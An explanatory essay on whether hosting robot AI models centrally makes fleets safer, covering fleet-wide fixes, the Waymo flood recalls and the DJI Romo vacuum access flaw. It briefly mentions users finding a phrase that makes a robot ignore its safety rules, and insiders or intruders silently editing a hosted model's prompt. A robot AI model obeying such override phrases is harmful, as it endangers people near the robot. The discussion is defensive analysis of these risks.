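# Is centrally hosted robot AI safer because flaws can be fixed across the whole fleet at once?

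## Where a robot's AI model runs and who can change it

Engineers program most factory robots movement by movement. A newer kind of robot gets its movements from a large AI model, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction in words into commands for the robot's joints. Such a model needs a powerful computer, which can be on the robot or elsewhere. A *hosted model* runs on servers and sends its outputs to robots over a network, while an *on-device model* is copied onto each robot and runs there.

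Where the model runs matters for safety because robots that use the same model share its flaws. A company that hosts the model can correct, restrict or withdraw it at once for its whole *fleet*, meaning all the robots that depend on the company's model, servers or updates. But the company does this through a *central channel* of servers, credentials and connections, which can also carry a mistake or an attack to every robot. How much weight the benefit and the risk each deserve depends on what passes between robot and server, and on who may change it.

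### One request, followed through both systems

ROSA, a research system from the chip maker NVIDIA, is an example of robot control by a hosted model (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026, *ROSA*). The robot uploads its camera images to a gateway, a program that receives requests from many robots and passes each one to a server whose graphics processor (GPU) holds the right model. The model returns an "action chunk", a short run of future movements. A small program on the robot converts the chunk into joint torques a hundred or more times a second, using force and position readings. The robot moves, takes new images and sends the next request.

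A hosted model's weak point is that its responses can arrive late. In the authors' sample configuration for a pick-and-place task, the action model has 200 milliseconds to return a chunk of actions. If it takes longer, the robot stops and sends the request again, and after a set number of late responses in a row (three in the sample), it calls a human. Engineers call this a *fallback*, meaning what a robot does by itself when the hosted model is missing, late or rejected.

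The network can add less delay than the AI models do. Jiang and colleagues put the delay from well-engineered factory Wi-Fi at under 5 milliseconds, compared with tens to hundreds of milliseconds for the action models and several seconds for the slower planning models. Modal (2026), a cloud company that runs models for the robotics firm Physical Intelligence, reports 10 to 15 milliseconds of added delay between robots and its data centres. That is the supplier's own figure, for servers near the robots, and an average is a poor guide to the occasional long delays that make a robot run out of instructions.

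The humanoid robots of the American company Figure run their AI on the device. *Helix*, Figure's announcement of its VLA, describes two GPUs inside each robot. One runs a model of 7 billion parameters seven to nine times a second. This model turns the camera image and the spoken or written command into a list of numbers that encodes what the robot should be doing, and stores the list in memory that both GPUs can read. The other GPU runs a much smaller network of 80 million parameters, which combines the latest list with the latest image and outputs positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Because the loop from camera to motor never leaves the robot, a server failure should not interrupt it, but a server also cannot correct it halfway through a task.

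### The planner and the motor controller

In Helix, a large, slow model works out what to do and a small, fast one turns that into movement, a division of labour that is now common. Robotics papers call the two models System 2 and System 1, after the psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers increasingly pair a reasoning model on a server with a compressed model on the device.

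*Where Does a Robot Think* (2026), by the chip-industry analysts Chiam, Fong and Shan, explains why the planner moves to the server. The planner updates only a few times a second, and the fast model can keep using the last plan until the next one arrives, so a wireless delay does little damage. The fast model itself cannot tolerate that delay. Limited battery power is another reason to move the planner. A current data-centre GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, while a humanoid carries a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours and draws a few hundred watts in ordinary motion.

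Developers differ in which parts they run on the server and which on the robot. ROSA puts the planner and the VLA on the server and leaves only joint control and safety stops on the robot. Figure keeps both layers on the robot and has since added a third, which *Introducing Helix 02* describes as a 10-million-parameter network that handles balance and contact a thousand times a second.

When a robot's AI is split between a server and the robot itself, a server fix can change only the hosted part. Suppose a kitchen robot has a hosted planner and an on-device action model, and it leaves a pan of hot oil hanging over the edge of the counter. If the planner chose a bad spot, the company can replace the planner, and every robot will have the correction at its next request. If the planner chose a good spot but the action model opened the gripper too early, replacing the planner won't fix the fault.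 The company can still stop the planner from assigning any task that involves hot pans. This is an *operating restriction*, a rule that keeps robots out of certain places, conditions or tasks without changing the model. It protects people but makes the robot less useful, and it works only if the planner can recognise a hot pan.

### Computing, control and sharing are separate matters

People who argue about hosting often conflate where the model runs, who controls its version, and how many robots share that version. These are usually linked in practice, but they can vary independently, and the safety argument changes when they do.

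*SOP* (2026) describes a research system for training VLAs on working robots, in which each robot runs its own copy of the model and uploads recordings of its work to the cloud. A training program there produces new model weights, which the robots typically fetch within seconds to tens of seconds and install at a safe moment, such as between two tasks. These models run on the robots but can be changed almost as quickly as hosted ones. A company can therefore fix a fleet quickly without hosting the model, provided the robots are online and it has the authority to replace their software. Companies may not match that speed with products in service, where they ought to test a new version first.

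Hosting does not guarantee central control either. If a factory runs something like ROSA on its own servers, the model is hosted, but the factory may well choose the version, and a correction installed there reaches only that factory's robots. A host can also keep two customers on different versions. Conversely, robots can share a version without central control. If a thousand owners download the same open model, their robots all have the same flaws, and no company can correct every robot.

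Three arrangements cover most of the cases that matter:

- **Hosted.** The model runs on a company's servers. The company changes it there, and each robot gets the new version with its next request.
- **Vendor-updated on-device.** Each robot runs its own copy, and the maker can install a new version remotely without the owner acting. A robot that is switched off or out of range keeps the old version until it reconnects.
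- **Owner-updated on-device.** Each robot runs its own copy, which changes only when the owner installs a new version. The maker can publish a correction and urge people to use it.

One robot can fall into two of these categories at once, for example when a hosted planner sends instructions to an action model that only the owner can replace. In such cases, it makes more sense to classify each layer than the whole machine.

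### What companies were using in 2026

Google's robot models use more than one hosting arrangement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced three models on 30 July: a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2, and a smaller VLA called Gemini Robotics On-Device 2. Google hosts the planner, and developers use it through an interface to Google's service, without special hardware (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, the planner outputs text. It can direct an action model but does not drive the motors itself, so a correction to it has the same limit as in the hot pan example.

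Parada does not say where the main VLA runs. She reportedly told The Verge that the original Gemini Robotics was a hybrid of cloud and on-device computing, but that is an older model, and the quotation comes from techyes' *Google deepmind on device ai robots gemini*, an unofficial copy of the article. On-Device 2 does run locally. Its data sheet, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), restricts it to trusted testers and recommends further layers of safety around it, but does not say who installs new versions. That could be the vendor or the owner, and the difference may matter more for safety than where the model runs.

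Figure says the original Helix runs entirely on the robot. It also showed two robots working together on identical weights, so on-device copies can share a version just as robots that use a centrally hosted model do. Figure does not explain how updates arrive, but it probably supplies them itself, since it makes both the robot and the model.

Sources disagree about where Physical Intelligence runs its models. Chiam and colleagues contrast its π0.7 model with Helix, saying that π0.7 runs off the robot on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, confirm the hardware. They report that the 5-billion-parameter model and its planner use one H100, and that the simplest version produces its output in 38 milliseconds. Four H100s generate "subgoal images", pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, in 1.25 seconds. But Modal says that Physical Intelligence's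 standard practice is to train its models in the cloud and download them to a GPU attached to each robot, using remote servers for robots that lack one. Physical Intelligence itself describes mobile robots that exchange data with a central inference server. The firm probably does both, depending on the robot, so π0.7 should not count as a clear example of central hosting.

The same firm provides the clearest case of the third arrangement. It has openly released an earlier model, π0.5, and Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* explains how to run it on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. Physical Intelligence does not install the copy that someone sets up by following this guide, and it cannot replace that copy unless the owner sets up an update service.

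ROSA is a prototype, tested on one real robot arm and on up to 64 virtual robots that replayed recorded images, with eight server GPUs. The paper gives three reasons for sharing servers: faster models, longer battery life and better use of expensive hardware. It does not list the ability to fix a flaw everywhere at once as a reason. Chiam and colleagues also argue from cost, and estimate that a shared GPU uses less scarce chip-making capacity per robot once it serves about seven robots. But on-board computers are improving too, and *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark for such hardware, describes running VLAs on the robot as increasingly feasible. Companies seem to be choosing where to run their models mainly for speed and cost, with the safety effects of either choice as a by-product.

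### Three kinds of flaw

A fix that works for one kind of flaw may do nothing for another, so it helps to keep three apart.

*Bad behaviour* means that the robot does something harmful even though its model works as built. Sharing a model version across robots matters most for this kind of problem. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that a common model can produce correlated errors across a fleet, and that each update can gradually erode previously safe behaviour without visible signs until a failure. Developers cannot test every situation before a release because the range of possible camera images is too large.

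A *security hole* lets an outsider read data from robots or command them. A robot with such a hole may behave perfectly for years until somebody finds it, so the hole won't show up in the robot's accident record before then.

*Loss of service* means that the robot stops or loses a function it needs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 fault incidents in a training run with 96 robots. Some incidents stopped several robots at once, and the run lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3 per cent. This figure measures lost work, not injuries. Stopping could be dangerous if a robot was lifting a patient, but is only a nuisance if it was folding shirts.

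If a company withdraws a hosted model to stop bad behaviour, every robot that depends on it loses service.

### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Direct comparisons of the safety of hosted and on-device robot fleets are hard to find, if any exist. The closest study, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), compares the speed of computing on the robot, on a nearby server and in the cloud. Its tool adds up the time each part of a model needs and the time each transfer takes, counting a network transfer as a fixed delay plus the size of the data divided by the bandwidth. The paper checks the tool against one real implementation, which reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. It assumes that the models are accurate enough to deploy, so its results do not measure how often a robot does something harmful.

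The evidence on safety therefore has to come from neighbouring technologies. Robotaxis are the most attractive comparison because they are heavy, they work among the public and their failures attract investigation. They are vendor-updated on-device systems, driven by software on computers inside the car, which the operating company updates. Their history can show how long a company takes to notice a flaw and replace the software in every car, and how one faulty version affects many cars, but not what happens when the model that steers is at the far end of a network connection. A robotaxi company can also usually order its own cars off the road, whereas the maker of a household robot has sold it to somebody who may object. Nor do vehicle rules automatically apply to robots. *Physical AI* (2026) treats the United Nations regulation on vehicle software updates, No. 156, as a precedent for robots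 and not as law that binds their makers.

Robot vacuums are closer to the household case, since private owners buy them and many models rely on the maker's servers for some functions. They are good evidence on security holes and on what owners lose when a service ends, but poor evidence on injury, because a vacuum is light and slow. Ordinary software has the longest record of central changes that quickly caused failures across many machines. It can show how far and how fast a bad change spreads, but not what happens when a robot fails while carrying something.

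## The case for central hosting: one fix reaches every robot

Some flaws in robot models will come to light only after release, and the harm they do from then on depends largely on how long the flawed model stays in use. If all the robots use one hosted model, the company only has to correct it once. If ten thousand robots carry their own copies, the correction has to reach every machine, and people near the ones it hasn't reached are still at risk.

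Defenders of central hosting can also point out that a flaw in an on-device model affects every robot the maker has copied it onto, just as a flaw in a hosted model affects every robot that uses it. They can use this to answer the main objection, arguing that hosting adds little to the danger of bad behaviour while giving the company a good deal more power to end it.

### From a quick restriction to full withdrawal

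*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what AI developers can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, from limiting particular users to shutting the model down. The paper is about large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but a company that hosts a robot model has much the same options. Suppose again that a kitchen robot leaves a pan of hot oil hanging over the edge of the counter, but this time its whole model is hosted.

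The company's quickest option is usually an operating restriction, such as the ban on hot pans. It can impose one before anyone knows why the pan ended up on the edge, but the restriction doesn't fix the flaw. If the robot misjudges edges in general, it will still put a knife or a glass on the edge.

A filter, which is a program that checks what goes into the model or what comes out of it, takes a little longer to write but takes away less of what the owner can use the robot for. Here it could reject any plan that puts a pan within ten centimetres of an edge, so the robot can go on frying. Filters suit planners better than action models. If a planner outputs text, another program can read it, but an action model outputs movements, and the same movement can be harmless over a table and dangerous over a child. To tell the two apart, the filter has to understand the scene about as well as the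 model does. Checking also takes time, and if the filter rejects a plan, the robot can only use its fallback.

Avride uses a centrally hosted model to watch for unusual situations around its delivery robots, which drive themselves with on-board computers. Nefedov (2026) explains in *Context is king* that each robot sends a camera snapshot to a vision-language model in the cloud every few seconds. The model looks for situations such as a crime scene or fresh cement and alerts a human assistant, who can watch the live feed. A written prompt defines what counts as unusual, so Avride could presumably add a new hazard for hundreds of robots by editing a few lines. This gives the company some of the benefit of central correction without hosting the model that drives. Nefedov, who runs the delivery business, does not want the hosted model to steer, arguing that the delay and the dependence on a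 connection would compromise safety. He hopes eventually to move even the monitoring model onto the robots.

The host can stop answering requests from a customer who uses a robot to break into houses, or who has found a phrase that makes the robot ignore its safety rules. This takes minutes once the host knows which account to block. The phrase will still work for the next person who discovers it, and a blocked customer may return under another name.

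If a recent update introduced the flaw, the company can return to an earlier version of the model (a *rollback*). Engineers can do this without diagnosing the flaw, as long as they have a saved copy that still works with the robots' current hardware and software. But a rollback also brings back every fault that the update had fixed, and it doesn't help if every earlier version has the same flaw.

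Retraining is slower but can remove the flaw itself. Engineers gather examples of the failure, train the model to behave differently and test the result. The tests have to cover much more than the pan, because an update can make previously safe behaviour unsafe. Even a successful fix may work only in situations that resemble the training examples.

The company can also withdraw the model by switching off its servers. This is quick, but every customer loses the service, so the company has reason to leave it until last. Withdrawal is the only measure that stops all the model's flaws, including those nobody has identified, which makes it valuable when the harm is serious and the cause is unknown. It doesn't fix software that runs on the robot itself, such as a faulty joint controller.

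### What happened after a Waymo car drove into a flood

The case of the robotaxi company Waymo shows that a quick restriction can come long before a lasting repair. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. Floodwater swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

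Waymo changed the rules for the whole fleet the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The restriction covered all 3,791 vehicles in the recall, according to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo owns every car, so it had no other owners to notify, and it knows what software each car runs.

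On 11 May, in the letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded that Waymo's remedy was still under development and required the company to amend its report with a description of it. Electrek (2026), by contrast, presented the recall as a fix that Waymo handled entirely by a remote software update, with no visits to a dealer. Waymo had restricted where and when the cars could drive, but the driving software could still slow down for standing water and then enter it. Returning to an earlier version of the software would probably not have helped either, since the recall covers two generations of the driving system, with production dates going back to March 2022.

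Waymo's cars entered floodwater again on 20 May, when a sudden downpour hit Atlanta and an empty car got stuck. Waymo said the car reached the water before the National Weather Service issued a flood warning and before the company's own triggers could take effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Journalist Rachael Knudsen was riding in another Waymo that day when it got stuck in a flooded church car park. A company agent reversed it out, but about 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

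The April restriction could not have prevented this because it kept cars away from predicted floods but did not change how they responded to unexpected water. When the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a flood from something like a burst water main, Waymo didn't answer.

After Atlanta, the company took the blunter step of not carrying passengers where storms threatened. By 21 May it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as well as San Antonio, where service had stopped in late April (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). It soon suspended service in Nashville too (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Suspending service in time protects people even if nobody understands the flaw.

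Waymo suspended its San Francisco service too late during the storm of 18 November. It watched the storm approach for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not suspend service until after 11 in the morning. By the mayor's count, at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo stopped the service as a precaution.

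The cars in San Francisco may not have had the same flaw as the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. The recall called for cars to refuse to enter a flood, but a car that refuses in the middle of a junction blocks the street.

It is also unclear whether Waymo has finished the permanent remedy. Engadget mentions a software update after the recall, while the Los Angeles Times mentions tighter weather limits and further software safeguards that Waymo said it was working on. Waymo restricted every car within a day, but seven months later the public still could not easily tell whether the cars would stop for deep water.

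An update can reach every car without correcting the behaviour. Waymo did complete a software remedy for another fault, which let its cars enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving while engineers worked on the problem, NHTSA noted, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But in November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes before it had a remedy, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The regulator is also examining whether an update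 from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing school buses.

Waymo's driving software runs in the car, so none of this depended on central hosting. Waymo could impose the restriction the same day because it could reach every car and had the right to decide where each one went.

### No robot stays on the old version

Hosting has an advantage over remote updates when robots are switched off or out of range. An on-device robot that has spent six months in a cupboard may start work with a six-month-old model before it downloads an update. If the model is hosted, the robot cannot use it until it connects to the server, which runs the current version.

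Central fixes are especially useful for security holes. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then look for machines that haven't installed it. A company can close a hole in its own servers without waiting for owners to act, as DJI did in 2026 for its Romo robot vacuums. Hosting the model centrally makes no difference if the hole is in a program on the robot.

Even the model itself is not always updated for every customer. A factory that has spent months adjusting its production line to one version may insist on keeping it, and a host that agrees is then bound by contract to keep running the old version. The factory's request is reasonable, since an update that improves robots on average may disrupt a process that already works. But the host knows which customers are on old versions and can overrule them in an emergency if the contract allows it.

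### A fault that one owner would see once

A company with a large fleet can notice rare faults that no single owner would recognise. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 days of use. The owner of one robot would wait about 27 years to see it, and would probably put it down to bad luck. In a fleet of 3,791 robots in daily use (the number in Waymo's flood recall), the fault would appear every two or three days. Within a fortnight, engineers could have four or five recordings to compare.

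An accident in one city can also lead to a fix for robots in other cities. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo changed the rules for its cars in dry Phoenix as well. If each car had been maintained separately by its owner, owners in Phoenix would have had to learn about the flood from the news, guess that their own cars had the same flaw, and work out a fix themselves.

Reports help only if somebody recognises the pattern and acts on it. Sixteen days before the San Antonio car ended up in the creek, another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city, WPXI reported. Waymo's chronology for the regulator begins with the second car. Perhaps the first incident looked like a one-off or involved a different kind of road. Either way, it was a warning, and it came more than two weeks before Waymo restricted the fleet.

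Hosting makes it easier to collect this evidence. The robot has to send its camera images with each request, so the host has both the model's input and the commands it returned. If the host keeps both, engineers can run the same images through a corrected version and check whether the output changes. The recording may not show what happened next, for example if the pan fell after the robot had turned away. The maker of an on-device model can get similar recordings, and perhaps better ones, by having robots upload them, as the robots in the SOP research system do. But it has to build that upload system and persuade owners to leave it on. Pooled detection depends on the images a hosted robot sends, but many people will not want a company to keep pictures of their kitchens, which gives them a reason to refuse one.

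### Access can end, but released weights stay out

AI governance researchers make a version of this argument that concerns misuse more than accidents. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposes that developers let people use a powerful model through a controlled interface instead of giving them the model itself. The developer then has to limit what people can use the model for and prevent them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane argues that both are easier when the model runs in the cloud than when the user has a copy.

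The difference between centrally hosted and openly released models is greatest after something has gone wrong. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models keep control over access so that they can restrict or withdraw a model later. They exclude openly released models from their framework because developers have almost no way to enforce such corrections on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the same point about "open-weight" models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

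Some robot models are already hosted centrally, while others can be downloaded. Google can refuse a request to its hosted planner, but Physical Intelligence cannot take back the copies of π0.5 that people have downloaded.

How much this matters for robots depends on what the owner wants. Nearly every owner will want a fix for a model that drops pans, so the developer of an open model mostly has to make sure owners hear about the fix and can install it. But someone using a model to stalk a neighbour is the least likely to install a version that refuses. Revocable access is therefore most useful against deliberate misuse, and much less useful against ordinary accidents, where a reliable update system could do nearly as well. A vendor-updated model falls between a hosted model and an open one, because the weights are on a machine in the owner's house, and a determined owner may disconnect the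 machine or copy them.

The governance argument leaves out some benefits of open release, above all that outsiders can inspect and repair a model themselves. It also comes from concern about general-purpose models whose misuse could cause harm on a very large scale. But misusing a robot model also requires a robot, which limits the damage one download can do while capable robots are expensive and few.

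### Stopping robots in the middle of a task

Withdrawing a model can itself hurt people. If the server stops responding while a robot is carrying boiling water or lifting somebody out of bed, the robot may be more likely to injure someone than it was with the flawed model. Withdrawal cuts off every robot at once, so if a company has ten thousand robots at work, some will be in the middle of a task like these.

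Robotaxi failures show what can happen when many machines stop at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) describes a system malfunction in April 2026 that left more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu motionless in traffic in Wuhan. Neither company had withdrawn a model on purpose, but a deliberate withdrawal that stopped cars in traffic could also block ambulances.

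Human help works badly when many robots need it at once. During the November storm in San Francisco, Infobae reported, one passenger waited through half an hour of failed attempts before Waymo's staff remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane. The mayor had counted at least five stranded cars. If a robot's fallback is to stop and ask for a person, as in NVIDIA's ROSA, a company that withdraws its model from thousands of robots needs either thousands of helpers or customers who are willing to wait.

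Defenders of hosting can reply that a company rarely has to cut the connection without notice. It can stop giving robots new tasks, let each one finish its task or put down what it is holding, and then switch off the model. It can also put an earlier version in place to guide the robots in the meantime. Waymo gave notice before its second pause in San Francisco, announcing it on a Sunday and stopping service at four the next morning.

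Whether a company should shut off a flawed model immediately or let the robots finish their tasks first depends on how dangerous the flaw is compared with a sudden stop. Suppose 10,000 robots are working, 2 per cent of them are doing something risky to interrupt, and one in a thousand of those interruptions injures somebody. Shutting off the model immediately would cause 0.2 injuries on average. If the flaw injures somebody once in 100,000 robot-hours, leaving the model on for another hour would cause at most 0.1, so the company should let the robots finish. If the flaw is ten times as dangerous, the extra hour could cause one injury on average, and the company should shut off the model immediately.

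A company cannot do this calculation well in the first minutes of an emergency, when it doesn't yet know how dangerous the flaw is. It can prepare by measuring how its robots behave when the model becomes unavailable, and by designing them to lower a patient or set down a pan without it. It also needs its customers' agreement, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers establish in advance with the businesses that build on their models that restrictions and shutdowns are permitted. A hospital with hosted robots would want to know this before it gets rid of its manual hoists. An orderly withdrawal still requires a working server that the company controls.

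## The case against central hosting: one mistake or attack reaches every robot

A company can withdraw a model in an orderly way only while its servers work and nobody else controls them. If the servers fail, an intruder gets in, or the company itself makes a bad change, people in thousands of homes and workplaces are in danger at once.

Critics of central hosting can accept that quick fixes make hosted robots safer most of the time. They worry about the rare day when one change or break-in does more harm than years of quick fixes have prevented.

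### From computer worms to class breaks

The argument is older than robot models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all the world's personal computers ran Microsoft's software and so had the same security holes. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, would therefore almost always find the same holes on the next computer. The paper compared this to growing a single crop, a "monoculture", which one blight can destroy.

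They point out that a second machine protects against random faults but not against an attack that can reach both machines. A spare helps when a motor burns out, because two motors rarely burn out on the same day. But suppose a hospital keeps two robots for lifting patients, and both use the same hosted model. If a new version of the model gets patients' weights wrong, the spare is as dangerous as the robot it replaces. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning that many units fail for one shared reason.

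Geer and colleagues wanted variety instead, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. For the hospital, that would mean buying robots from two companies that use different AI models.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later described the attacker's side of the problem in *Class Breaks* (2016). He defines a "class break" as a security flaw that defeats a whole class of systems at once. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every door, then publish the method for people with no skill to use. Schneier compares the old kind of risk to house fires, which strike one home at a time, and the new kind to floods, which hit the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Unlike floods, though, attackers study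 the defences and look for gaps.

This makes a good safety record less reassuring than it looks. Schneier imagines driverless cars that are "much safer than people-driven cars, until suddenly they're not". A fleet of hosted robots could likewise run for five years with few injuries and still have a security flaw that lets an attacker command all of them.

Simultaneous failures are also harder to deal with. In an interview with SecureWorld, Schneier pointed out that cars break down at different times, so repair shops can keep up. Ambulances and emergency wards also depend on emergencies being spread out. A hundred robot injuries over a year would barely add to the workload of a city's hospitals, but if a hundred happened in an hour, some people might wait too long for treatment.

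However, Geer and colleagues were writing about copies of software on separate computers, and two of their points favour hosting. They thought societies could defend a few unique, valuable systems well because experts can concentrate on them, while ordinary users' machines are the weak spot. They also observed that security holes accumulate when users don't install fixes. The fix for the hole that the Slammer worm used was six months old when the worm struck. With a hosted model, experts have one place to defend and robot owners don't have to install anything.

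Weimer (2003), replying on a security mailing list, agreed that diversity was good but said he would rather see companies spend enough on defending a uniform system. He wrote that most had taken no countermeasures. Diversity also makes more work for a host, since a company that splits its fleet between two different models has to find and test two corrections.

Hosts may not spend enough on defence. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that markets reward companies for cutting spare capacity and backups, and that a company whose product fails pays only a fraction of what the failure costs everyone else. A robot company may face larger claims than a software company if its robots injure people, but it can't pay out more than it has. It would therefore still have a reason to underinvest in defence if a disaster could cost more than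 the company is worth.

### Three routes to the whole fleet

A faulty release can reach every robot without anyone intending harm. Suppose engineers retrain the kitchen robot's model to keep pans away from the edge, and the new version also grips glasses too tightly. Their tests don't include thin glass, so the version passes. Every working robot has the fault at its next request to the server, and the first glass could break and cut someone's hand within minutes. A rewritten instruction or a mistyped server setting could have the same result, and staff may test these less carefully because they look like small changes.

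The second route is misuse of the central channel. An intruder has to find a vulnerability or steal credentials, but an insider, such as an engineer who updates the model, already has access. The insider's changes may also look like ordinary work until robots start misbehaving. Unlike an accidental fault, either attacker can choose a moment when most robots are busy. A hosted model is an attractive target because it receives camera images and sends out movement commands all day, so someone who controls the server could watch people and move the robots near them.

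Robots can also lose the service altogether if a server breaks down, a network fails, or the company goes bankrupt. They then stop in the middle of tasks, as they can after a deliberate withdrawal, but without notice or any chance to finish. The hospital that followed Geer and colleagues' advice by buying from two robot companies could still lose both kinds of lifting robot in one outage if both companies rent their servers from the same cloud provider.

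Household robots already depend heavily on servers. Galaxus' *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots*, an article from an online retailer, says that current robot vacuums can hardly work without the cloud. Makers can reduce that dependence. The Chinese drone maker DJI announced a "Local Data Mode" for its vacuums, in which the robot processes everything itself and uploads no video or maps, according to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*. Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reports that by October 2026 DJI's newer vacuum, the Romo 2, could keep working offline. This is easier for a vacuum than for a robot that gets all its movements from a large model on a server, because that robot has only its fallback when the server is unavailable.

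### Nothing to install, so nothing to refuse

All three routes can also affect on-device robots that rely on the maker's updates or servers, but hosting removes one barrier, the robot's signature check on new models. A well-designed vendor-updated robot receives a new model as a file with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It checks the signature before installing the file. An intruder who breaks into the download server but doesn't have the key can't make the robots accept a false version.

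Somebody can change a hosted model's behavior by altering the model, the written instructions sent with each request, or the server setting that decides which version a customer gets. The robot installs nothing, so it has no new file to check and its owner sees no new version number. The robot's next commands still come from the usual server over the usual encrypted connection. If Avride can add a hazard to its monitoring model's prompt by editing a few lines, somebody else could remove one just as easily.

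A signature shows who approved a file, not whether the file is safe. A careless maker can sign a bad model, and an insider with the key can sign a malicious one. A host can also require signatures and a second person's approval inside its own data centre, which may be stricter than anything a small maker of on-device robots does. But the customer has to trust that the host does this, and can refuse a change only by switching the robot off.

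Software on the robot can still check the commands it receives, and might reject a movement that is too fast or too forceful, whoever sent it. This would protect people from some of the worst things an intruder could do with a strong robot arm. It would do little about the pan of hot oil, because a robot can leave a pan on the edge of a counter while moving slowly and gently.

### One customer and 7,000 robot vacuums

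In February 2026 a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and obtained the digital token that proved he owned it. In effect, the servers checked that he was a customer but not which robots were his, so they treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries.

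Azdoufal could see live camera images, listen through microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneXL (2026) noted that the fault also reached some of DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. Azdoufal showed The Verge, the technology site he had contacted, that he could access DJI's live servers for the United States, China and the European Union. Separate regional servers offer little protection if the company has made the same mistake on each.

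DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, during a routine internal review, and that two independent researchers then reported it. Its statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, also lists three security certifications that the Romo held. If the Romo held them before the discovery, none of the assessments had led DJI to fix the problem.

DJI made two server-side fixes, on 8 and 10 February, according to DroneXL. Kumari reports in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that the first fix did not reach everywhere at once. Azdoufal demonstrated the problem to The Verge on Tuesday 10 February. By then he could no longer drive the reporter's Romo or use its camera and microphone, but he still had some access. By the next morning, his program could not reach any robots, including his own.

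Other faults remained after these fixes, and DroneXL reported that at least one was still open on 17 February, a week after the second fix. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* mentions a way to view video without the security PIN, among other problems. DJI's statement describes the main fault as fully resolved, and Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* quotes the company as calling it "resolved". Neither gives a date by which the remaining faults were fixed, so the public record shows only that at least one lasted a week or more after the second fix.

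Azdoufal's control over the robots' movement is less certain than what he could see. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he said he could control the robots remotely as well as look and listen through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. He probably could drive at least one robot besides his own, but DJI had blocked driving by the time of the demonstration, so the reporter did not see it work on the test Romo. SlashGear credits him with control of 6,700 robots, which may be true, but being able to read data from that many machines does not prove that all of them would move on command.

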